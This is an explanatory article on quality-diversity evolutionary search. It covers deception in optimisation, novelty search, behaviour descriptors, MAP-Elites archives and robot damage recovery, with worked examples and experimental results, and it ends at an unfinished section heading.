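# Quality-diversity search for populations of learned agents: minimal criteria, archives and coverage

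## Searching for many good agents instead of one

Quality-diversity search is a family of evolutionary computation methods for building a large collection of agents that are each good at a task but approach it in different ways. An agent here is anything that people judge by what it does, such as a robot controller, a game-playing network, a program or a language model. Most search methods return a single best solution. In *Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) describe the goal of quality-diversity search as a collection whose behaviour is as varied as possible, with every member performing as well as it can.

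Such a collection is useful to engineers. A cost function rarely captures everything a designer cares about, so designers run an optimiser, dislike the result, change the function and run it again. In *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020) suggest giving designers a few thousand good and different designs, so they can choose using criteria they never wrote down, such as looks or ease of manufacture. A robot with many ways of walking can also switch to another when a leg breaks.

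### The evolutionary loop

Most quality-diversity methods build on an older procedure, the evolutionary algorithm. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a chapter of the textbook *Neuroevolution* by Risi, Tang, Ha and Miikkulainen (2025), gives the example of a simulated two-legged robot that must cross rough ground without falling over. A small neural network controls the robot. At each moment the network receives 24 numbers, including ten distance readings, the joint angles and signals of contact with the ground. It passes them through two hidden layers and outputs four numbers, which set the turning force of four motors. The network's weights, which are adjustable numbers, determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A list x of all the weights describes one controller completely, so searching for a good walker means searching for a good x.

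The search starts from a population, a set of candidates that usually have random weights. The simulator runs each one and returns its quality (also called fitness), a number that measures how well it performs the task. For the walker, quality increases with the distance covered and decreases slightly with motor effort, and a controller that completes the course gets roughly 300 points. Selection then makes the better scorers parents and removes the others from the population. Variation operators make new candidates from the parents. Mutation copies one parent and changes some of its weights at random, while crossover combines the weights of several parents. The children join the population and the loop repeats.

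This loop does not require a gradient, which is a calculation of how the score would change if a weight moved slightly. It needs only a score at the end of the run, so it suits tasks whose outcome is known only at the end, such as a game won or lost.

However, the loop rewards luck, because the ground differs from trial to trial and a weak controller on an easy stretch can outscore a strong one on a hard stretch. In the textbook's experiment, scoring each controller by its average over 16 trials produced a final controller that averaged more than 300 points over 100 further trials, enough to count as solving the task. Without the averaging, the best controller scored about 220 to 230.

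### Deception

Selecting the highest-scoring candidates makes sense if small changes to good candidates lead to better ones. Researchers call a problem deceptive if those changes lead to a dead end instead. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) studies such problems with a simulated robot, again controlled by a neural network, that has a fixed time to drive through a maze. The robot's score is a constant minus its distance from the exit when time runs out. Some corridors head straight for the exit but end just short of it.

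Suppose the best controller so far drives into one of these corridors and halts 10 units from the exit, with a wall in between. The open route first leads away from the exit, so a controller that has learned only the first part of it halts 40 units away. The second controller is more useful, since a few more turns would complete the route, but it scores 30 points less. *The Basics*, another chapter of the textbook, describes the simplest kind of evolutionary search, which keeps only the best candidate and creates the next generation by making small changes to it. Whenever mutation produces the start of the detour, this search discards it and keeps controllers that stop a little closer to the wall. To get out, it would need a single mutation that produces the entire detour.

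A larger population delays the loss of diversity but may not prevent it. Descendants of the best candidate gradually take over, and once the candidates all resemble one another, crossover has nothing new to combine. Mutation is then the only source of change, and the search is little better than random, according to the chapter *Searching for / utilizing diversity*.

On the harder of Lehman and Stanley's two mazes, evolution that rewarded closeness to the exit succeeded in 3 of 40 runs (a later passage of the paper gives 4), and evolution with random scores succeeded in 4 of 40. They then ignored the exit and rewarded each robot for stopping far from where other robots had stopped, a method they call novelty search. With the algorithm otherwise unchanged, it solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs. A robot that stops in a dead end where others have stopped receives almost no reward, while one that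 stops partway along the detour receives a good deal.

The half-finished detour is a stepping stone, an agent that is not the goal but can lead to a better or newer agent. People seldom recognise stepping stones beforehand. In Picbreeder, a game in which players bred pictures by choosing the ones they found interesting, one line of descent ended in a skull. The textbook describes its ancestors as looking like a crescent moon, a comet, a drop of water and a mask. When researchers tried to evolve the same skull directly, scoring each picture by its distance from the target, they got the rough outline but never the details.

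Searching for novelty alone can also fail. Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, so that a robot could always stop somewhere new by driving into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the exit solved it in 2. A search for novelty alone also doesn't distinguish a robot that walks well from one that falls over in a new way. Quality-diversity methods select for quality as well as novelty, but they make an agent compete mainly against others that behave similarly.

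### The problem in symbols

Evaluating a candidate x now yields two results. One is its quality, f(x). The other is its behaviour descriptor, b(x), a short list of numbers or labels that records how the agent behaves, as distinct from how well. For a walking robot, *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) gives the pattern of foot contacts as an example; one could write it down as the share of time that each foot spends on the ground. The quality-diversity problem, as Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues define it, is then:

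> for every attainable b, find the x with the highest f(x) among all x such that b(x) = b.

Quality-diversity search looks for a set of agents, the best one for each way of behaving. For example, suppose behaviour is defined by how often each foot touches the ground. A brisk walker has each foot on the ground 60% of the time and scores 300. A slow walker has the same foot pattern and scores 250. A hopper rarely puts its right foot down and scores 140. The brisk walker and the hopper belong in the set if no agent with the same foot pattern as theirs scores higher. The slow walker does not belong, even though it outscores the hopper, because the brisk walker has the same foot pattern and a higher score.

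The word "attainable" is needed because no agent can have certain descriptors. In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) give the example of robots whose combination of height and weight is physically impossible. In practice nobody has a list of the attainable values, so a gap in the results may mean either that no such agent exists or that the search missed it.

If the descriptor is continuous, the definition contains infinitely many problems, one for each value of b. Practical methods therefore keep a finite collection of agents, called the archive, in which agents with similar enough descriptors compete for one place. Often they divide the descriptor space into cells and look for the best agent in each.

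There is also no way to compute weights directly from a desired behaviour. An agent's descriptor is known only once the agent runs, so the search has to change the weights, run the agent and measure its descriptor. Mouret and Clune remark that if one could step directly from one descriptor to the next, an exhaustive search of the descriptor space would be enough.

### Neighbouring problems

Ordinary optimisation looks for the single x with the highest f(x) and ignores b. Quality-diversity search looks for that agent too, since the best agent overall is also the best among those that behave like it. Someone who wants only one agent can therefore run a quality-diversity search and take the top scorer, though many of the evaluations will go to hoppers. On a deceptive problem, this can still find a better agent than ordinary optimisation does. Mouret and Clune evolved small networks to recognise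 patterns on an eight-pixel retina, and their method found a better single network than an evolutionary algorithm that selected for performance alone, with the same number of evaluations. They think deception is the likely reason.

Multimodal optimisation goes further and collects several peaks of f. It does not aim to keep the hopper if a slight change to its gait would raise its score, because the hopper is on a slope rather than at a peak. Quality-diversity search still keeps the best hopper, because it treats every region of behaviour as equally worth filling.

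Multi-objective optimisation also returns a set of candidates. The user chooses several quantities to maximise, and the method discards any candidate if another is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. The remaining candidates form the Pareto front. If the quantities are speed and lightness, the method discards a robot that is both slower and heavier than another. Quality-diversity search may keep the same robot if speed is the quality and weight is a descriptor, because being heavy is then neither good nor bad. The archive keeps the fastest heavy robot even if every light robot is faster.

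The two problems are close enough to translate one into the other, as Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization*, did. They spread a large number of target descriptors over the behaviour space, 10,000 for example, and gave each target t an objective of its own. Apart from a change of sign, the objective is

> f(x) · exp(−‖t − b(x)‖² / γ²),

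which is high when the agent is good and behaves almost as t prescribes; γ sets how fast the credit fades with distance. One agent cannot do well on all 10,000 objectives, so the method looks for a small set of agents in which at least one does well on each. The translation works because the objectives are now places in the behaviour space. Nobody has to decide that heavier is better than lighter.

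A simpler approach is to run an ordinary search many times with different random seeds, the numbers that fix its random choices, and pool the best agent from each run. Mouret and Clune describe an earlier project on simulated soft robots that produced an impressive range of bodies, but only across separate runs. Within each run, the search settled on one design and spent most of its time on close variants of it. The robots also rarely used one of the four available materials, a stiff one resembling bone, although the experimenters tried many settings to encourage it. A new seed may produce a different design, but it doesn't direct the search towards robots with more of the stiff material, larger robots, or any other kind the user wants to see.

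One way to find many good agents is to run a separate search for each cell and reject every candidate that falls outside it. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues explain why this is wasteful with the example of a six-legged robot that learns to walk in all directions. The search for walking forward discards settings that make the robot turn right, so the search for turning right never receives them. Those settings might also have been a stepping stone to walking forward. The central hypothesis of the field, in their account, is that solving all the problems together is likely to be faster than solving them one by one. It assumes that good agents with similar behaviour will have similar parameters, which is plausible for neighbouring walking directions but has to be checked in other cases.

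There is some evidence that searching for many different agents at once helps find better ones. Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of the best networks in their retina experiment and found that most had parents from nearby regions of the archive, though their longer lines of descent often passed through many regions. They also cite a direct test from 2015 by Nguyen and colleagues, in which one joint search found better agents for each cell of the archive than separate searches did.

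### From novelty search to language models

Lehman and Stanley proposed novelty search in 2008, in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, as a way around deception. In 2011 they worked on virtual creatures, which under ordinary evolution tend to converge on whichever body shape is easiest to exploit. To counter this, *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* rewarded a creature both for being unusual and for outperforming the creatures most like it. MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune described in 2015, simplified the approach by using a grid that holds one best agent per cell. Pugh and colleagues introduced the name "quality diversity" the same year. Quality-diversity research began to involve language models around 2022. Lin and colleagues list content generation, the search for inputs that defeat language models,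 and algorithm design among the uses of quality-diversity methods. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), by Dai, Meinardus and colleagues at Sakana AI, evolves the language models themselves by combining and altering their weights.

"Coverage" has two meanings in this research. Archive coverage is the share of an archive's cells that hold at least one agent. Task coverage, which Dai and colleagues report for their populations of language models, is the share of problems that at least one member of a population solves.

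## Behaviour descriptors: what makes two agents different

A behaviour descriptor b(x) records what the agent x does in its task. For a robot in a maze, b(x) might be the two coordinates of its final position. The designer's choice of b determines which agents count as different.

Differences in agents' parameters don't reliably predict differences in their descriptors. Two robots whose networks have entirely different weights may drive into the same corner and get the same descriptor. In *Quality Diversity*, Pugh and colleagues point out that a collection of genetically different candidates may therefore contain many that behave alike. Conversely, a tiny change to one weight may send a robot down the other branch at a fork and give it a very different descriptor. The descriptor also depends on the trial. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*,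 list the robot's starting state, the length of the trial and the environment among the factors that affect it, and hold them constant.

A behaviour descriptor records how an agent behaved without ranking it against other agents. In a maze, the descriptor could be the two coordinates of the agent's final position. Stopping in the north corner is neither better nor worse than stopping in the south corner until someone adds a quality function, such as closeness to the exit. Closeness can be calculated from the same final position, but it reduces the two coordinates to one number and loses the agent's direction from the exit.

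### The novelty score

Novelty search uses the descriptor to measure how unusual an agent is. The score is the mean distance from the agent to its k nearest neighbours in descriptor space:

> ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(b(x), b(μ₁)) + … + dist(b(x), b(μₖ))]

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the agents whose descriptors lie closest to b(x), among the current population and an archive of earlier agents. The experimenter sets k, often at 15 or 20.

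Suppose k = 2 and three robots have stopped at A = (0, 0), B = (5, 0) and C = (5, 12). The distances are 5 from A to B, 12 from B to C and 13 from A to C, so:

- ρ(A) = (5 + 13) / 2 = 9
- ρ(B) = (5 + 12) / 2 = 8.5
- ρ(C) = (12 + 13) / 2 = 12.5

C is the most novel and has the best chance of becoming a parent. Now a fourth robot stops at (5, 13). C's two nearest neighbours are now 1 and 12 units away, and its score drops to 6.5, below both A and B. C behaves as before, but its part of the maze is no longer new, and the reward keeps shifting to places few agents have been.

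### Novelty search against fitness search

Lehman and Stanley tested the novelty score in 2011 on mazes and on a walking robot, comparing novelty search with fitness search, which selects by quality alone. Both searches ran with the same settings and used NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. In the mazes, the descriptor was the robot's final position, and the novelty score used squared distances. Each run was limited to 250,000 evaluations, and a robot solved the maze if it finished within five units of the exit.

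On the easier maze, both searches succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and fitness search 56,334. Random selection succeeded in 21 runs. On the harder maze, where fitness search almost always failed, novelty search took 35,109 evaluations on average when it succeeded. Novelty search also found smaller networks, with about 25 connections in its solutions to the easier maze, compared with 67 for fitness search.

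The second task was to make a simulated two-legged robot walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. The robot had six axes of movement, and its network received only two signals, showing whether each foot was touching the ground. Fitness search rewarded distance from the start. For novelty search, the descriptor was the position of the robot's centre of mass, sampled once a second, so two gaits ending at the same spot could still count as different.

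Across 50 runs, the walkers from novelty search covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those from fitness search. The best novelty walker covered 13.7 metres and the best fitness walker 6.8 metres. A repeating stepping motion emerged in 80% of the novelty runs, while more than 40% of the fitness runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps.

The maze result has held up in later work by others. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), novelty search needed 19,814 evaluations on a maze of medium difficulty, while fitness search needed 48,186. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), fitness search took about twice as long as novelty search on a medium maze and failed in all 50 runs on each of two harder mazes. Novelty search solved one of those harder mazes in 14 of 50 runs.

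### Why ignoring the goal can work, and when it doesn't

It seems odd that a search could reach a goal sooner by ignoring it. Lehman and Stanley's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On a deceptive problem, selecting for closeness to the goal throws away stepping stones such as the half-finished detour.
2. Novelty search rewards any behaviour unlike earlier ones, so it can keep the stepping stones without anyone identifying them in advance.
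3. The number of different behaviours is manageable, because walls and physics limit what a robot can do and a great many networks produce the same behaviour.
4. New behaviours tend to appear in order from simple to complex, because NEAT begins with small networks. Once a robot has fallen over in all the easy ways, it has to stay upright for a step to do something new.

Reaching the goal is a new behaviour, so novelty search should reach it eventually, and on a deceptive problem it may do so before a search that optimises for the goal. Novelty search has no pressure to improve a solution once it has found one, so Lehman and Stanley suggest tuning its results with an ordinary optimiser. They do not conclude that novelty search is better in general.

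Critics dispute the third premise. If there are too many ways to be different, the search can end up exploring only differences that don't matter. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) warns that most of the effort may go to behaviours irrelevant to the task, and *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) adds that descriptors with dimensions unrelated to the task can have the same effect. Cuccu and Gomez reported in 2011 that on a task with a much larger solution space, selecting for novelty alone had no advantage over selecting for fitness. Novelty search's failures in Lehman and Stanley's maze without outer walls also support the objection.

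However, a long descriptor doesn't necessarily cause the problem. Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times during each trial, which gave a descriptor of 400 numbers, and novelty search still solved the hard maze about as quickly as before. In the maze without outer walls, the descriptor had only two numbers. The problem seems to depend on how easily an agent can get a new descriptor. A robot in the closed maze had to learn to steer around walls to produce a new path, but in the open maze it only had to drive a little further into empty space.

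Long descriptors can also make agents hard to tell apart by their novelty scores. As the number of dimensions grows, a point's nearest and furthest neighbours are often almost equally far away, as *BR-NS* (2021) notes. Most descriptors in novelty search have fewer than eight numbers.

Very coarse descriptors can also work. Lehman and Stanley laid grids over the hard maze and treated all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Performance barely changed until the grid shrank to 4×4. With only 16 possible behaviours, the search took 117,107 evaluations, about three times as many as usual, but still found the exit.

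One way to limit useless novelty is to reward novelty only in agents that meet a minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail condition described in a later section. Another is to choose a descriptor for which new behaviour tends to be useful.

### Alignment between descriptor and quality

Pugh and colleagues call a descriptor aligned with quality if finding new behaviours also tends to lead to better ones. They give two signs of alignment: agents with the same descriptor have nearly the same quality, and the best attainable quality is similar in neighbouring parts of the descriptor space. An agent's final position in a maze has both properties.

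Their experiments compared that descriptor with a poorly aligned one, which divided each trial into five equal parts and recorded whether the robot mostly faced north, east, south or west in each. This gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible behaviours, and a robot can produce any of them without getting near the exit. They ran 15 search methods 20 times each on three mazes, one small and two large. The large mazes chained several sections, each about as hard as Lehman and Stanley's hard maze.

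On both large mazes, every method that used only the direction descriptor made less progress than plain fitness search. On the harder maze, only one of these methods reached the exit, in 2 of its 20 runs. Every method that used the final position, alone or with directions, made more progress than fitness search. So novelty search does not by itself protect against deception, and with a poorly aligned descriptor it can do worse than fitness search.

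The variety people want is usually unaligned with quality. For example, someone may want walking creatures with different numbers of legs, but searching for new numbers of legs doesn't teach anything to walk. Pugh and colleagues therefore also measured each method's QD-score, which sums the quality of the best agent found for each of the 1,024 direction patterns. Searching by direction scored well on the small maze. On the hardest maze, methods that searched by final position alone scored higher than methods that searched by direction, because they got far enough through the maze to find good agents.

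Using both descriptors at once worked best overall. The most consistent method rewarded agents for reaching new final positions, for showing new direction patterns, and for outperforming agents with similar direction patterns. By QD-score, it was among the best on all three mazes, clearly first on one of the two large ones and statistically tied for first on the other. The combination is less useful to someone who only wants to reach the exit, because the best methods using final position alone made more progress on the hardest maze. Pugh and colleagues kept the descriptors separate because joining them into one list would multiply the number of possible behaviours.

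To check alignment in practice, they suggest running plain novelty search with the candidate descriptor and seeing whether it beats fitness search. One of Lehman and Stanley's experiments indicates that a weak descriptor can pass this test. They used the fitness score itself as the descriptor, so robots counted as different if they stopped at different distances from the exit. That descriptor has both signs of alignment by construction, and novelty search using it solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, compared with 4 for fitness search. With the robot's final position as the descriptor, novelty search solved it in 39. Distance is a worse descriptor because a robot at the start of the correct detour and a robot in a dead end on the other side of the maze can be equally far from the exit, and once the search has found one, the other no longer counts as new. Besides being aligned, a good descriptor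 has to distinguish stepping stones from dead ends.

### Three hard cases

The first hard case is a descriptor that records noise. If the descriptor includes the reading of a broken sensor that returns random values, a robot that never moves gets a new descriptor in every trial. Novelty search then keeps rewarding copies of that robot, and an archive divided into cells fills with them.

Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, describe the mistake precisely. Let D(x, f, K) be the probability that after K generations of mutation a descendant of x has quality f. If D is the same for two agents at every f and K, they are equally promising, and giving them different descriptors makes the search explore the same prospects twice. Copies of the motionless robot fit this description exactly. Nobody can compute D for a realistic problem, since that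 would require knowing the quality of every possible descendant. Kistemaker and Whiteson use it as a tool for analysis, and their experiments on an artificial task and on mazes largely supported the predictions they drew from it.

In the second case, a trivial agent can fill the descriptor space. Doncieux and colleagues give the example of a maze robot whose descriptor is the direction it faces at the end. The robot can reach every possible value by spinning on the spot, without exploring anything. Pugh and colleagues saw something similar in their small maze. In three runs of MAP-Elites with the direction descriptor, the search filled all 1,024 cells, but the archives contained little worth using because many cells held robots that only drove around inside the trap near the start.

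The third case is two different strategies with the same descriptor, which *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) calls conflation. For example, two robots may stop at the same point after taking different routes. Merging them saves work if both could lead to the same later agents, but if only one is a stepping stone, the search may discard it. Conflation is also a loss for someone who wants the variety itself, because an archive with one place per final position cannot hold both routes, even if the second would be useful when something blocks the first.

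### Where descriptors come from

For most descriptors, an engineer who knows the task picks a few measurements by hand, as in all the maze experiments above. *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025), a study of evolved sounds, notes that this takes expertise and may miss important relationships. The engineer may also need to revisit the choice whenever the robot, its task or its surroundings change.

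An alternative is to learn the descriptor from raw data, as AURORA does (Grillotti and Cully, 2021, *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*). Each agent's trial produces sensory data, such as a camera image of 12,288 numbers. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct data, reduces the image to a short code, by default ten numbers, which serves as the descriptor. AURORA retrains the autoencoder on data from the agents found so far, often at first and then less often, and recomputes every stored agent's descriptor each time.

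Grillotti and Cully compared AURORA with a search that used a hand-made descriptor, the final position, on three simulated tasks: a maze robot, a six-legged walker and an arm that pushes a puck. In all three, AURORA reached almost as many different final positions as the hand-made search, without being given position as a descriptor. It also found variety that the hand-made descriptor misses. In the puck task, the sensory data recorded the puck's whole path, and AURORA found more varied paths to the same end point. The walker ended in more varied postures, and in some runs it learned to roll onto its back. However, AURORA's agents in the puck task had lower average quality when compared by final position. *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) also found very little loss of performance when AURORA's learned descriptors replaced hand-made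 ones.

A learned descriptor can only reflect what the sensors recorded, and the method does not distinguish useful differences from useless ones. For example, rolling over may help a robot that has to recover from a fall but not one that only has to walk.

Texts need descriptors too. In *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026), a language model turns each text into 768 numbers that reflect its meaning, a second procedure reduces these to two, and the method adds explicit features of the text. The reduction is fitted once and then kept fixed, so the same text always gets the same two numbers. In *EliteReplay* (2026), a language model draws up a vocabulary of strategies for solving database queries and assigns each candidate query to one of them. The model is instructed to describe the structure of the computation, never the wording or formatting. This guards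 against the noise problem, since rewording a query can easily make it look new.

To describe language-model agents, Dai and colleagues use a skill vector, a list with one entry per task, which is 1 if the model solved the task and 0 if not. With five tasks, a model with the vector (1, 1, 0, 0, 1) solved the first, second and fifth. A model with (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) differs from it in two places, and the distance between vectors measures how different the models' abilities are. This doesn't require dividing the space into cells first. Unlike a final position, a skill vector also reflects quality, because more ones mean more solved tasks. It records only success, so two models that solve the same tasks by different methods get the same vector. A later section describes how Dai and colleagues use these vectors to select models.

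### Descriptors written by a language model

A language model can also write the descriptor as code. Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026) tried this in *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, using a simulated robot arm and four tasks: grasp a mug, turn on a hot-water tap, open a drawer by at least 10 centimetres and slide a mug at least 5 centimetres across a table. The user describes the task in ordinary language, and GPT-4o writes everything else the search needs.

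It first writes a success condition, a test of whether a motion achieves the task. It then writes three candidate quality functions. For the mug, these were the mug's height, the gripper's closeness to the mug, and whether the two were touching, each averaged over the trial. The method runs a short preliminary search with each function and keeps the one that produces the most successes.

To define the descriptors, the model separately lists four moments in the trial and four things to measure. In the mug task, the moments are the start, the first contact between gripper and mug, when the mug leaves the table, and the end. The measurements are the gripper's position, the gripper's orientation, the mug's position, and whether the mug is touching the gripper or the floor. Combining every moment with every measurement gives 16 descriptors. The search, a version of MAP-Elites that prefers successful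 agents as parents, keeps a separate grid for each descriptor, and each new motion competes for a place in each one.

Garrabé and colleagues compared this with three other methods that used the same number of evaluations. One used a single quality function and a single descriptor from the language model. Another used a success condition, quality function and descriptor written by experts. The third was an ordinary genetic algorithm with a quality function from the language model and no descriptor. They ran each method five times per task.

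Archives built with different descriptors are hard to compare because each descriptor defines variety differently. To compare them, Garrabé and colleagues first checked every motion against a success condition that experts had written and the language model had not seen. They then projected the successful motions from all methods onto the same hand-made descriptor, which for grasping was the gripper's position when it first touched the mug. Each entry below gives the average number of successful motions, followed by the size of the archive after projection.

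| Task | 16 written descriptors | One written descriptor | Hand-made descriptor | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the mug | 403.3 / 375.5 | 144.7 / 140.5 | 5.8 / 5.8 | 0 / 0 |
| Open the drawer | 2,720.4 / 334.4 | 110.0 / 97.0 | 113.2 / 113.2 | 0.6 / 0.6 |
| Turn on the tap | 13,492.2 / 85.0 | 7,932.0 / 85.0 | 85.0 / 85.0 | 525.6 / 84.6 |
| Slide the mug | 85,518.0 / 140.6 | 4,028.2 / 137.6 | 109.8 / 109.8 | 455.2 / 8.6 |

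After projection, the 85,518 successful motions in the sliding task shrink to about 141 that differ by the common standard, hardly more than the 138 from a single written descriptor. On the tap, even the genetic algorithm does about as well as the rest. The 16 descriptors produce clearly more variety only for grasping and the drawer, where results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 180.5 around the 375.5 grasps.

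The hand-made descriptor did surprisingly badly at grasping, given that the projection used the same descriptor. Garrabé and colleagues explain that it captures much of how grasps differ but is hard to fill. A motion that never touches the mug has no first contact to record, so early in the search there are few agents to breed from. Many of the written descriptors, such as the gripper's starting position, are easy to fill. They supply plenty of parents, while the other grids collect the variety that matters. Garrabé and colleagues expect the hand-made descriptor to overtake the written ones on the common measure in runs longer than the 50 generations they used.

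The experiment does not show whether the gain comes from the language model or from the use of many descriptors. Garrabé and colleagues did not test a version with several hand-made descriptors because, they explain, nobody has yet established how to design one for this kind of task. The drawer results suggest that the number of descriptors matters a great deal, since a single written descriptor did slightly worse than the hand-made one. Pugh and colleagues had found a similar benefit in their mazes with two hand-made descriptors.

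## The archive: which agents are kept

An archive has limited room and most new candidates resemble agents already stored, so every method needs a rule for which agents to keep. MAP-Elites (Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites) uses the simplest rule in wide use, which is to keep only the best agent in each grid cell.

### MAP-Elites step by step

Mouret and Clune describe the algorithm roughly as follows:

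1. Choose a quality function and a descriptor, and divide the range of each number in the descriptor into intervals. Each combination of intervals is a cell.
2. Create some random agents, evaluate them and put each in its cell. If several land in the same cell, keep the best.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random, with equal chances for all, and take its elite as the parent.
4. Make a child by mutation, crossover or both.
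5. Run the child and measure its quality and descriptor.
6. If the child's cell is empty, store the child. If the cell has an occupant, keep whichever of the two is better.
7. Go back to step 3 until the budget runs out.

Suppose the agents are two-legged walkers, and the descriptor gives the share of time that the left and right foot spend on the ground. Each share is low (below a third), middle or high (above two thirds), so there are nine cells. The first five insertions might go like this:

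| Agent | Parent | Left, right | Quality | Cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (random) | 0.50, 0.55 | 120 | middle, middle | enters an empty cell |
| 2 | none (random) | 0.80, 0.20 | 40 | high, low | enters an empty cell |
| 3 | agent 1 | 0.45, 0.80 | 90 | middle, high | enters an empty cell |
| 4 | agent 3 | 0.55, 0.60 | 110 | middle, middle | loses to agent 1 |
| 5 | agent 2 | 0.60, 0.40 | 150 | middle, middle | replaces agent 1 |

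The archive now looks like this, with the left foot across and the right foot down:

| | Left low | Left middle | Left high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right high** | empty | 90 | empty |
| **Right middle** | empty | 150 | empty |
| **Right low** | empty | empty | 40 |

Agent 4 is not in the archive because it walked like agent 1 and scored lower, even though it outscored agents 2 and 3. Agent 2 remains, with a score of only 40, because no other agent hops on its left foot. It is also the parent of the best walker so far. A search that kept only the top scorers would probably have dropped agent 2 before it had any children.

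### The first experiments

In 2015 Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on three problems. They call their paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo all the experiments, so the numbers are provisional. They measured the quality of the best single agent, the share of cells filled, reliability and precision. To calculate reliability, they divided the quality of each elite by the best quality any method found in that cell, then averaged over all the cells that any run had filled, counting cells the current run left empty as zero. For precision, they took the same average over only the cells the current run had filled.

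The first problem was the eight-pixel retina. MAP-Elites placed each network on a grid according to its total connection cost and its modularity, and the grid's final size was 512 × 512 cells. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites did better on all four measures than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling, and novelty search with local competition, a 2011 method that rewards creatures for outperforming similar ones.

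The second problem was the soft robots, which had rarely used the stiff, bone-like material in earlier work. Each robot filled part of a block of 10 × 10 × 10 small cubes, and its quality was the distance it covered in 10 simulated seconds. The descriptor was the percentage of bone and the percentage of cubes filled. A single run of MAP-Elites produced robots at most levels of both. Among robots that filled about 75% of the block, for example, those with 10% bone resembled fast rabbits, and as the share of bone rose, the designs gradually became more like slow turtles with heavy shells. The grid also showed, without anyone having looked for it, that at about 7% filled, upright sheets one cube thick moved unusually well because of a quirk in the simulator.

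MAP-Elites had much higher reliability and filled far more cells than the two evolutionary algorithms it was compared with. But its best robot was not significantly better than theirs, and its precision was lower. The other algorithms used all their evaluations on a few cells and did well there, while MAP-Elites spread the same number over thousands. These results come from only five to eight finished runs per method.

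The third problem used a physical arm, too complicated to simulate, with three motors joined by flexible drainpipes. The descriptor was the horizontal position of the arm's tip, divided into 64 intervals, and the quality was the tip's height. With a few hundred trials, MAP-Elites found high positions across the whole range, whereas random sampling and a systematic sweep of joint angles left gaps where high positions were rare.

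### A robot that limps

The best-known use of a MAP-Elites archive is to help a six-legged robot recover from damage. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014, published in *Nature* in 2015), Cully, Clune and colleagues built the archive in simulation and let the damaged robot search it.

Each gait had 36 parameters, six per leg, which set how far, when and for how long the joints moved. Quality was the distance walked in five seconds. The descriptor was the share of time each leg spent on the ground, rounded to one of five values, which gave 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. MAP-Elites started from 400 random gaits and ran for 40 million evaluations on a simulated, undamaged robot. This took about two weeks on a 16-core computer and filled roughly 13,000 cells.

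The stored speeds are predictions for a healthy robot, so many of them are wrong after an injury. Trying every stored gait would take more than a day, at about eight seconds each. Cully and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation instead, a method that chooses each trial using a statistical model of the results so far. After one trial, the predicted speed of a gait with descriptor b is approximately

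> μ(b) = P(b) + s · (measured speed − stored speed of the tested gait),

where P(b) is the speed stored in the archive, and s falls from 1 towards 0 as b gets further from the tested gait's descriptor. For example, suppose the archive predicts 0.30 metres per second for a gait and the damaged robot manages 0.05. A similar gait with s = 0.4 and a stored speed of 0.28 drops to 0.28 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.18. A single failure therefore lowers the predictions for a whole family of gaits, such as those that lean on the broken leg.

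The robot then tries the gait with the highest sum of predicted speed and a small bonus for uncertainty, without needing to diagnose what is broken. It stops when a gait it has tried reaches at least 90% of the highest speed the model still predicts for any gait.

Cully and colleagues tested this on the physical robot with eight separately built archives, running each one five times per condition. They compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait that moves three legs at a time. The speeds in the table are in metres per second, and those for the gaits the robot found are medians.

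| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait found |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four damage conditions, the robot took a median of 66 seconds and 8 trials to find its new gait. Most recoveries took between 24 and 134 seconds.

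Cully and colleagues tested which parts of their method mattered by removing them in simulation, with a different leg missing from the robot each time. After 17 trials, the full method reached 0.26 metres per second. Picking gaits from the archive at random reached 0.21, and Bayesian optimisation that searched the archive without using its stored speeds reached 0.20. Bayesian optimisation over the 36 raw parameters, with no archive, reached 0.04, no better than the hand-designed gait on a damaged robot. So most of the benefit came from having thousands of decent and different gaits to choose from.

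The same approach showed a clear limit on a robot arm that had to drop a ball into a bin. The arm reached the bin every time in 12 of 14 damage conditions, but in only 60% and 80% of attempts in the other two. The postures that would have worked in those two conditions were too different from any in the archive. The descriptor recorded only where the gripper ended up, so the archive held only one posture per position.

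### Too many cells

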